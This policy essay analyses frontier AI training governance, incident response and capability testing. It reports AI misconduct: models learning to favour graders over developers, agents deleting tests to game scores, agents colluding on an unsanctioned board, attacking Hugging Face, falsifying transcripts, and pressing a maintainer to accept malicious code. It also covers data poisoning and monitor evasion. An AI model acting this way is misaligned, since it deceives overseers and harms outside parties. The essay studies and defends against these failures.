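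The doubt that a private company can resist a state is well founded for vetting, because governments have records and legal powers that companies lack. It is also reasonable for chips, because governments have not shared some of their protective technology. The doubt is much weaker for limiting the rate at which data leaves the enclave and banning unsigned code near the weights, because a company can do both without anyone's approval. The difficulty of reaching SL5 is therefore a poor reason to postpone those two measures.

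Nevo argues, correctly, that developing these tools would not in itself slow AI progress, because companies need not use them all immediately. But moving a model into an enclave would slow research, so a company in a close race would have a reason to delay it. Nevo leaves open whether the government should eventually require companies to use the tools, pay them to, or let them choose. If companies can choose, one could keep the most capable model elsewhere even after the government had spent tens of billions of dollars on secure data centres.

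## Approving and supervising a training run

Even a developer with perfect physical security has to decide whether to start its next training run and whether to let it continue. The general frameworks give little help with either decision because they treat training mainly as something to document. Under MAP 2.3, for example, NIST has organisations record how they selected data and designed experiments. The annex to ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on the quality, origin and preparation of data.

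NIST calls for a decision on whether development should proceed, but it doesn't specify what evidence the decision needs, how often to repeat it during a run, or which findings would rule out proceeding. A developer could therefore document a run perfectly without ever having a reason to stop it.

This made sense for the systems the drafters had in mind. A bank trains a fraud detector by running calculations on stored records, and it can examine the result before connecting it to anything. A reinforcement learning agent, however, runs commands during training, while its developer is still learning how it behaves. NIST's draft AI 800-1 does tie further development to the risk of theft, but it excludes accidental harm. Developers' own risk processes can also start late. OpenAI's frontier governance framework, which draws on ISO/IEC 42001, applies its risk process to models deployed externally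 and only "in some cases" to those deployed internally.

### How training can make a model less trustworthy

In reinforcement learning, what the grader scores highly may differ from what the developer wanted. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research studied whether a model can learn to please the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They then tested which preference each version followed, and found that later versions followed the grader's more.

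Because all the versions came from one run, a difference in design or pretraining can't explain the trend. The beliefs were artificial, however, and developers normally add safety training before release, so the experiment doesn't show how far a released model would favour its grader. For anyone supervising a run, the trend means that good test results go out of date, since good behaviour in the second week is weak evidence of how the model will behave in the sixth.

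### Before the run: forecasts and data

The developer first forecasts what the model will be able to do, since protections must be ready by the time the model has those abilities. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes predicting some aspects of that model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. Other abilities were harder to predict. Even a poor forecast is worth recording, because if the model greatly exceeds it, the developer has a reason to stop that is hard to explain away later.

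The next step is to review the training material. For reinforcement learning, this includes the environments, meaning the tasks together with their tools and graders. Suppose an agent must repair a program until it passes ten tests, and the grader counts only failed tests. If the agent can delete the tests, it can get full marks without repairing anything, which researchers call reward hacking. Training then makes the agent more likely to do this again.

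OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines that address this problem. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed Chinese account by 卜, lists automated and human reviews of the data, adjustments to graders, and the use of AI agents to find and repair faulty environments. Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is in a test and changes its behaviour. These measures are sensible, but an assessor cannot test a requirement to review the data until it has a pass mark.

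A limit on deliberately poisoned data has to be a number of documents rather than a percentage, because researchers found in 2025 that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a hidden weakness stays roughly constant as models and their training data grow. A rule that tolerates one bad document in a million would allow 100 in a collection of 100 million, but 10,000 in a collection of 10 billion. For a large collection, the limit would be far too small a number for random sampling to find.

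Developers can make sure they train only on the data they reviewed by recording a digital fingerprint of every approved file and having the training software reject any file that doesn't match. An assessor can test this by changing one file and checking that the software rejects it. The fingerprint check doesn't catch poisoned data that the reviewers missed, but it stops anyone from adding more after the review.

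### What a safety case for training has to prove

OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they start or continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) connects safety cases with the decision to deploy a system, so a safety case for training has to begin earlier than usual.

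The idea of covering training isn't new. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed safety cases for decisions about both training and deployment, and divided the possible arguments into four kinds. Applied to a training run, each has an obvious way to fail:

| Argument | What could undermine it during training |
|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause a catastrophe | It becomes more capable as the run continues |
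| The controls would stop it from causing one | Somebody discovers a flaw in them |
| The model could cause one but can be trusted not to | It behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| Credible AI advisers judge it safe | The advisers share its faults |

For its own research, OpenAI currently relies on the second. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's November account, OpenAI believes that alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) can't yet prevent harm by itself. A safety case for one of its runs therefore depends mostly on containment and monitoring, and is no longer convincing if either has a flaw.

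Writing the case also involves deciding what it covers. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the designer becomes responsible for things outside their control. For a training run, the boundary should surely include the grader and the monitoring staff. It is less clear whether it should include a later model that learns from the output of the model being trained.

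Long doubts that these methods work for advanced AI, because applying them raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems behave. OpenAI partly agrees. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, since each new level of ability brings new complexity. For now, safety cases are more useful for finding weak arguments than for proving that a run is safe.

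### Who can refuse a run

Under the September guidelines, someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in its argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report. The training team must respond to this report. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. According to 卜, any one of them can veto the run.

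An individual veto is a much stronger check than a majority vote because one worried reviewer can stop the run, but it works only if the reviewers reach their own conclusions. If each of the three independently had a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, all three would miss it one time in eight. If they all relied on one summary with the same chance of revealing the flaw, they would miss it half the time. The dissenting report helps by giving them a second document to read.

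IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, adds that performance reviews should hold the senior managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident. This gives them a reason to care about safety before something goes wrong. It could also tempt them to hide incidents if the company marks them down for every one, so the reviews should reward prompt reporting.

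OpenAI also wants internal oversight bodies, such as its Safety and Security Committee, to see the safety case, and auditors to have enough access to verify it. That access has to include the evidence behind the safety case. For example, to check a claim that monitoring covers every agent, an auditor needs to compare the monitoring records with a list of the jobs that ran.

### During the run: tests, alerts and automatic pauses

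Safety cases are out of date almost as soon as training resumes, so developers need to test intermediate versions of the model. They also need to allow for growth between tests. In an invented example, a developer must not let a model exceed 60% on a hacking test without stronger protections. It saves a version for testing every two weeks, each test takes a week, and scores rise by about four points a week. A version that just passes may be followed by three weeks of further training before the next result arrives:

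3 weeks × 4 points = 12 points

The developer should therefore stop at 48% unless the stronger protections are ready. If abilities might jump suddenly, the developer needs a larger margin or more frequent tests.

Monitoring covers the time between tests. OpenAI's guidelines call for high recall, or catching nearly all cases of known kinds of misbehaviour, which usually means more false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by a set deadline, the affected run pauses automatically. The guidelines also describe a plan for pausing every related run when a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case.

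The automatic pause is a real control, because an assessor can trigger a test alert, tell the staff to ignore it and time what happens. It also stops a company with too few reviewers from leaving alerts unanswered. If a monitor raises 1,000 high-priority alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, the work takes 167 hours, enough for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A company with ten reviewers would have to hire more, improve the monitor, accept frequent pauses, or quietly give most of the alerts a lower priority, which an auditor should look out for.

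Staff can acknowledge an alert quickly without resolving it. 日本時事新聞 reports that when a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. A deadline for acknowledging the alert would have made no difference. A stricter rule would pause the run unless someone with the authority to clear the alert did so within a set time, but false alarms would then interrupt more runs.

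### After the run: tracing a model's outputs

A problem found after training may already have spread to other models. Developers use models to write training material for other models and to grade those models' answers. If a grader favoured deceptive answers, deleting it does not fix the models that learned from its scores.

OpenAI's guidelines include a way to identify every later use of a misaligned model, so that the developer can undo the effects where necessary. They also call for tamper-proof records of what agents did in reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use. An assessor could test whether a company can trace a model's later uses by choosing an old model at random and asking for a list of everything trained or graded with its output. A company that needs three weeks of searching through old messages to produce the list doesn't have this control.

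Tracing contaminated training data is easier than repairing a model trained on it. A developer can remove a bad document from the next training set but can't simply delete its effect from existing weights. The developer may have to return to a version saved before the contamination and repeat the later training, possibly at great expense. Waiting before using a new model could avoid some of this repair. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

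### What OpenAI has put into practice

OpenAI said it was already starting to put its September recommendations into practice and that they were likely to change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives firmer information about several of them. The company has introduced safety cases, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

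According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI monitors everything that its frontier models produce in research. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers didn't build a stop function into their own programs. Output also stops if the central system becomes unavailable. OpenAI goes well beyond NIST's general call for a way to deactivate a system by specifying a time that an assessor could measure. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and most of the delay on 20 September came before the order.

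The public evidence for the dissenting report, the individual vetoes and auditors' access is weaker, because it rests on OpenAI's September statement that it was putting its recommendations into practice. Publishing the number of runs that reviewers vetoed or sent back would help, although a count of zero could mean either that the runs were very well prepared or that reviewers were reluctant to object.

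The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not pretraining. A model in pretraining takes no actions, so it is much less likely to cause a control incident, but someone could still poison its data or steal its weights, and the developer may be building abilities it has no protections for. A condition for starting pretraining would address these risks before the developer has used months of computing time that it will be reluctant to waste.

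### Pauses as a control

Frontier developers have paused or delayed major training at least three times since August 2026:

| Developer | What stopped | How long | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its newest model intended for release | Two weeks | An unreleased model's access to outside systems during testing |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model's limited internet access |
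| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident |

In August, OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These decisions show that a frontier developer can voluntarily stop valuable work, which some people had doubted. But a pause reduces risk only if the developer uses it to fix something, and outsiders can judge the pause only if they know what needed fixing.

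The September pause does fairly well on this test. OpenAI investigated the cause and added two independent safeguards before resuming. However, outsiders couldn't follow it from the start, since IT之家 reported the announcement on 29 September, nine days after the pause began.

Restarting a training run can be as risky as starting one, and the pressure to proceed is greater because expensive chips are sitting idle. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy report on OpenAI's restructuring, says the company's nonprofit parent must answer for decisions that include how quickly training resumed after the July incident. It argues that OpenAI made commitments to state attorneys general about this type of decision. A safety case could prevent some of these disputes by specifying, before the run begins, which repairs a restart would require and who would confirm them.

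Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would use its six-week delay of a large training run to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. The postponement is probably shorter than the delay partly because researchers keep finding improvements while the large run is on hold.

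A delay of two or three days is a poor result if the purpose is to give society more time, but its brevity matters less if the purpose is to finish particular security work before more valuable weights exist. Anthropic could make the delay easier to judge by listing that work and reporting in January whether it was finished.

### Thresholds shared between companies

A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for common standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed, as a starting point, that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise those limits over time. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate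 safeguards before going beyond each limit.

The first threshold would centre on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model has reached this threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model always gives the correct next fragment a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options.

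Perplexity has practical advantages as a shared measure, since it takes little compute to calculate and developers can follow it throughout pretraining. But companies can compare scores fairly only if they use the same text and correct for differences in how their models split it into tokens. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone could miss a dangerous improvement.

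OpenAI left open both the first cutoff and the evidence needed to pass. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of its current effect, since it would stop nothing as it stands. Still, companies can negotiate over a number once they have agreed on what to measure, and a shared rule would remove some of the commercial penalty for stopping.

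A shared threshold wouldn't determine who judges the safeguards. A developer that has reserved thousands of chips and promised investors a new model has a strong reason to accept its own safety case. Each of the senior reviewers at OpenAI can veto a run, but they all work for the company, which wants the run to continue.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that even outside auditors would solve this. Westover argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to let progress continue. Companies might then continue dangerous work with the auditors' approval. Westover also compares waiting for a dangerous model with braking only at the edge of a cliff.

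Westover criticises safety cases used to decide whether a company may deploy a model. Requiring a case before training means stopping earlier, which answers part of the cliff objection but not the problem of judgement. One of Westover's alternatives would avoid that problem by barring the use of any model for AI research until it is six months old. An inspector could check the date without deciding whether the model was trustworthy. But the rule would also delay harmless models, including ones that could help with safety research, and six months is no easier to justify scientifically than a cutoff on a test.

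Outside judges would at least have less to lose from refusing a run. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, much as the Pentagon stations staff in weapons factories. Outsiders now typically arrive only after something has gone wrong. An examiner on site could read the dissenting report before the run started and check whether a pause had really begun. To do more than observe, the examiner would also need the power to stop the run.

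## Preparing for and responding to incidents in training and testing

An examiner who can stop a training run must first learn that something has gone wrong, and the developer then needs a response plan. The general frameworks call for such plans, but mainly for products already in use. MANAGE 4.3 of the NIST framework calls for organisations to track, respond to and recover from incidents, and to tell the people affected. The annex to ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control on informing a system's users. A model in training or testing has no customers to inform, and anyone it harms may not know about the test.

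### What counts as a control incident

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA deals with control incidents, in which an agent takes a significant action that breaks its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. Those limits can concern the task or human oversight, and they can be explicit or implicit. An action can be a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the company. A near-miss falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

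Two hypothetical cases show how a control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident. In the first, a criminal hides an instruction in a web page, and a company's agent reads it and sends the criminal the company's files. This is a cybersecurity incident, but the agencies wouldn't treat it primarily as a control incident, because an attacker gave the instruction. In the second, a company asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent places a $50,000 order without permission. This is a control incident, but the security team may see nothing to investigate, because nobody has broken into anything and no data has leaked.

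The agencies distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents by the role of the AI system. In a control incident the AI system is the source, while in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative causes both.

NSA's press release of 20 October defines control incidents more narrowly than the full guidance does, as actions "with real-world impacts". An agent's failed attack on a stranger might not count under that wording. The full guidance's definition is the better one to follow, since a more capable agent might succeed in the same attack.

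### The incidents of 2026

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 made contact on an unsanctioned message board, where they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would mark their work, not to steal the answers.

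The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had mostly received tasks that were impossible by mistake. They also believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built such a check.

OpenAI relied on isolation that didn't work and on tasks that nobody had shown to be solvable, though solvability can be hard to establish in advance. It launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, when the message board had been busy for days, which suggests that the staff running the test didn't know about the board. METR's investigators did not examine OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, so they could explain the agents' behaviour better than the company's.

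The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases this was only because someone was vigilant.

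None of the agents escaped from the test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. This was standard in its hacking tests at the time, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also explains. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a badly configured task led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI had also not told the agents that deceiving people was off limits, so the rule they broke was implicit.

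Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during Anthropic's own tests, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened in test environments from the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic accepts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this was partly a failure of operational security.

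Anthropic also had trouble finding all the cases. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what an agent wrote and did) from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic did not discover a fourth incident, from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. Under the US definition, many of the tests with accidental internet access were arguably near-misses. A company that counted only incidents would record four events and could miss how often it had accidentally given an agent internet access.

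On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases of unintended actions by Claude. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and accessed data that should have required a token or payment. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

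### Ten practices in five stages

Companies already have a method for dealing with ordinary break-ins, and NIST's guide to it, SP 800-61, dates from 2004. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes the 2025 revision as guidance for cybersecurity incidents. The method's four traditional phases are preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review afterwards. In a workshop abstract from NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who manages incident response at Amazon Web Services, argues that every phase needs rethinking when attackers target a model, a training pipeline or an agent. NIST, NSA and CISA group their ten practices into five stages.

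Practices 1 and 2 cover preparation. Ordinary preparation includes keeping an inventory of systems, giving people only the access they need, saving clean backups and rehearsing a response. For AI agents, the agencies say operators should also tell each agent the limits of its task, stop agents from communicating outside the intended channels, and restrict any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. Where possible, operators should also limit network access to an approved list of sites, which an assessor can test by trying to reach a site that isn't on the list.

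A more unusual instruction is to design security assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes. This would have helped Anthropic's test partner, since a single configuration error exposed real systems. Staff also prepare by running drills, setting up a channel for outsiders to report problems, and working with independent auditors.

Practices 3 and 4 cover **detection**. Security teams normally look for intruders, and AISI discovered its problem this way on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. Because an agent under test isn't an intruder, a monitor has to check whether each action fits the task.

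Operators must also check and protect their monitors. OpenAI's agents did extensive research into altering their own transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Operators can reduce the risk of tampering by storing a second copy of the record where no agent can reach it. They can test a monitor by staging a harmless out-of-scope action and seeing whether anybody responds.

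Practices 5 and 6 cover the response to an incident. After a break-in, investigators preserve logs and isolate the affected machines. When an incident involves an AI agent, they also need the agent's written reasoning, which may be the best evidence of its motive, but there can be far too much of it to read. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

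Shutting down one misbehaving agent may not be enough either. In the UK incident, an agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. Later that day it disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

Under practice 7, **Recover**, the agencies want operators to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. A hacked company can often restore its systems from a clean backup and carry on, but restoring a test environment would give the same agent the same opportunity again.

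After an incident, developers may need to fix the model as well as the test environment. Anthropic attributes its incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to Claude's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and isolating the test environment better would not correct either problem. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. Such an investigation could take months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

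**Report** (practices 8, 9 and 10). The operator may be the only one who knows about a control incident, so it has to find the victims, whereas a company that discovers a break-in knows that it is a victim itself. The guidance has separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and informing the public. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes reporting, which means formally notifying an authority, from sharing, which means a continuing exchange of lessons among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

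Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is slightly harsh, since operators who follow the guidance would contact victims and give them a way to get in touch. But an operator can't contact the victims of an incident it hasn't noticed, and victims may not know whom to call. For example, an agency that finds a strange entry in its web forms has no obvious reason to call an AI developer.

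### The UK incident as a checklist

AISI's account is detailed enough to estimate what each practice would have achieved there.

| Practice | What happened at AISI | Probable effect on this incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Agents had open internet access | Prevented most of it |
| 2. Staff readiness | The team began its review within minutes | Shortened it |
| 3. Monitoring | General monitoring raised the alarm after three days | Shortened it, by days |
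| 4. Checking the monitors | No monitor was built for this test | Shortened it, if a trial had exposed the lack |
| 5. Evidence | Staff and software reviewed all 122 runs | Recorded it |
| 6. Shutdown | All runs ended within an hour | Shortened it |
| 7. Stronger containment before resuming | AISI paused its riskiest tests | None, but could prevent a repeat |
| 8. Affected parties | GitHub, which hosted the software project, helped remove what the agent had left | Recorded it and limited the after-effects |
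| 9. Government | AISI briefed the authorities the same day | Recorded it |
| 10. Public | AISI published a report a week later | Recorded it |

Only the first practice would probably have prevented the incident, mainly by limiting internet access. Clear instructions would have been worth having but are weak protection by themselves. OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

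A list of approved sites wouldn't have fully solved the problem, because AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, and programmers keep many tools on GitHub, where the agent posted its malicious code. A better rule would allow downloads from such a site but block posts to it.

AISI responded well after the alarm. It acted quickly, within an hour, and took only a week to publish an embarrassing report. But it lost three days because nobody was watching the test as it ran, so an organisation that can't adopt all ten practices at once should start with network limits and live monitoring.

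### Making test environments safer

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, had resumed most testing by 1 October. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had by then made three changes. It tightened controls on internet access, so staff must now justify access each time instead of granting it by default. It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. It also reassessed how it designs tests and added checks that the intended solution works.

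Six weeks later, Australia published *Securing AI testing environments*, which is for any organisation that tests the hacking abilities of models or agents, including businesses that want to use them for defence. Its four key actions are to work out how an agent could misuse its tools and access, to limit agents' permissions and give them passwords that expire quickly, to test emergency shutdown procedures, and to learn from incidents.

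The two approaches agree on the most important point, that containment shouldn't depend on the model behaving well. The Australian guidance cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and AISI now assumes when designing tests that a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

Australia's and AISI's measures also complement each other. Australia's short-lived passwords would limit what an agent could do with access it had kept or passed on, and a rehearsed shutdown is more dependable than an improvised one. AISI's check that a task can be solved is not among Australia's four key actions, but it deserves to be. Unsolvable tasks helped trigger the OpenAI incident, and tasks that wrongly looked unsolvable contributed to AISI's. The check wouldn't prevent all misbehavior, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task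 properly.

Australia's guidance covers only test environments, not systems in everyday use. An agent being trained with reinforcement learning can do the same damage as one being tested, so a developer would need to apply the same precautions to training. The US practices cover both training and testing.

### Severity scores and voluntary practices

The US agencies leave severity scores for future work, along with guidance on using AI systems to probe the defences of critical systems. In the meantime, under practice 2, each organisation should establish its own scoring. Some of the other practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity, so a developer that scores an incident low could decide that it needn't do as much about it.

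The cases Anthropic disclosed in October show how much severity scores could differ. Anthropic considered them much less severe than its earlier hacking incidents, which is reasonable if severity means damage to computers. An organisation that acted on a form Claude should not have submitted might give more weight to the wasted work and how long the mistake went unnoticed. A common scale would need to cover at least the harm done, the harm narrowly avoided and the time until discovery.

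Responsibility for incidents is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work, along with an update to SP 800-61. Anthropic's four hacking incidents involved its own model and a partner's faulty environment. Unless their contract said who would watch for internet access, Anthropic and the partner could each have assumed that the other was doing it.

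All ten practices are voluntary, although the NSA and its partners "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them. Britain's AISI also does not seek to mandate requirements. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes an effort to develop good practice with industry that could later inform formal standards.

There are decent reasons for this. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, and a fixed list could soon protect only against older agents. Harsh consequences could also discourage openness. METR's investigators knew that their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in after an incident.

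Voluntary practices should work best where the developer benefits directly. Agents can damage a developer's own systems, so the developer has a reason to contain and monitor them. It gains much less from telling a third party about an attack that the third party hasn't noticed, especially if the news leads to a lawsuit. The case for a binding duty is therefore strongest for reporting. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would give developers a reason to look less carefully, so a reporting duty would have to come with a duty to monitor.

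## Testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders check

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had a good reason to run the tests that led to the incidents of 2026. A company's safety framework sets protections according to a model's capabilities, so the company can't follow its own rules until somebody finds out what the model can do.

NIST devotes one of its framework's four functions, Measure, to testing. Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation chooses metrics, starting with those for its most significant risks, and documents any risks that it will not or cannot measure. Under MEASURE 2.1, it documents its test sets, metrics and tools. A developer could do all this without running any test that might reveal a dangerous ability. NIST doesn't specify which tests a frontier model needs, how hard testers should work to draw out its abilities, or what result should change a decision.

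More detailed guidance arrived in 2026. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks that a computer can score). In July, government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union published advice for outside testers in *Best Practice*, a document on automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

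### From a threat to a test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could take over a company's computer network without human help. The developer begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. Here, the attacker is a criminal gang that wants a ransom and has no skilled hackers.

The developer then decides how closely to imitate the threat. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common approaches. The least demanding is to compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer judged safe. Another is to test one skill that experts think the gang lacks, such as finding a way in. The most direct is to simulate a large part of the attack. Comparing scores works well for a model that is weaker than its predecessors, but developers usually worry about a model that beats all of them,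 and the comparison can't show that such a model is safe.

The developer chooses a simulation and builds practice computer systems, each with a secret file for the agent to find. A computer can easily check whether the agent found the file. However, a practice system without defenders is easier to attack than a real one. The network advises testers to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and warns that automatic scoring favours whatever a machine can score. If the gang would also have to avoid a security team, the developer should include one in the test or say that it was left out.

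### Drawing out the ability

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability, but also because it refuses, misunderstands the instructions or runs out of time. Testers therefore adjust its prompts, tools and reasoning time to see what it can do at its best, a process called elicitation. They also record whether the model's safeguards were on, because a refusal is evidence about the safeguards but little evidence of what someone could do with the model after getting around them.

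The network recommends that testers explore with two to five tasks, tune their methods on 70% to 80% of the total, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result. Otherwise they may find settings that suit those particular tasks and overestimate the model's capabilities. The network calls tuning and reporting on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

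Under this split, a developer with 100 practice networks would have only 20 to 30 left for the result it reports. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that testers with a very large set can use a smaller share for tuning.

The network doesn't specify how much elicitation is enough, or whether versions of a test that use fewer resources count as good practice. A developer could base the amount of elicitation on its threat model. If it is worried about a crime syndicate with ten professionals, several months and $1 million, two afternoons of adjusting prompts won't show what that syndicate could get out of the model.

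### Comparing the model with people

A score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It averages the times of the successful attempts and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

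The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An average of successful attempts leaves out people who give up after six hours, for example, even though their attempts show that a task is long.

To assess the risk from the gang, the developer needs to measure how far novices get with and without the model, rather than compare it with professionals. This requires a human uplift study, which is slower and more expensive than an automated test.

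### What 30 failures can prove

Suppose that the agent attacks a practice network 30 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The highest success rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the agent succeeds less than about one time in ten. That would be little comfort to a victim. At a success rate of 9.5%, a gang would need only seven tries for an even chance of getting in, and it can keep trying at little cost. Ruling out lower rates takes many more attempts:

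| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

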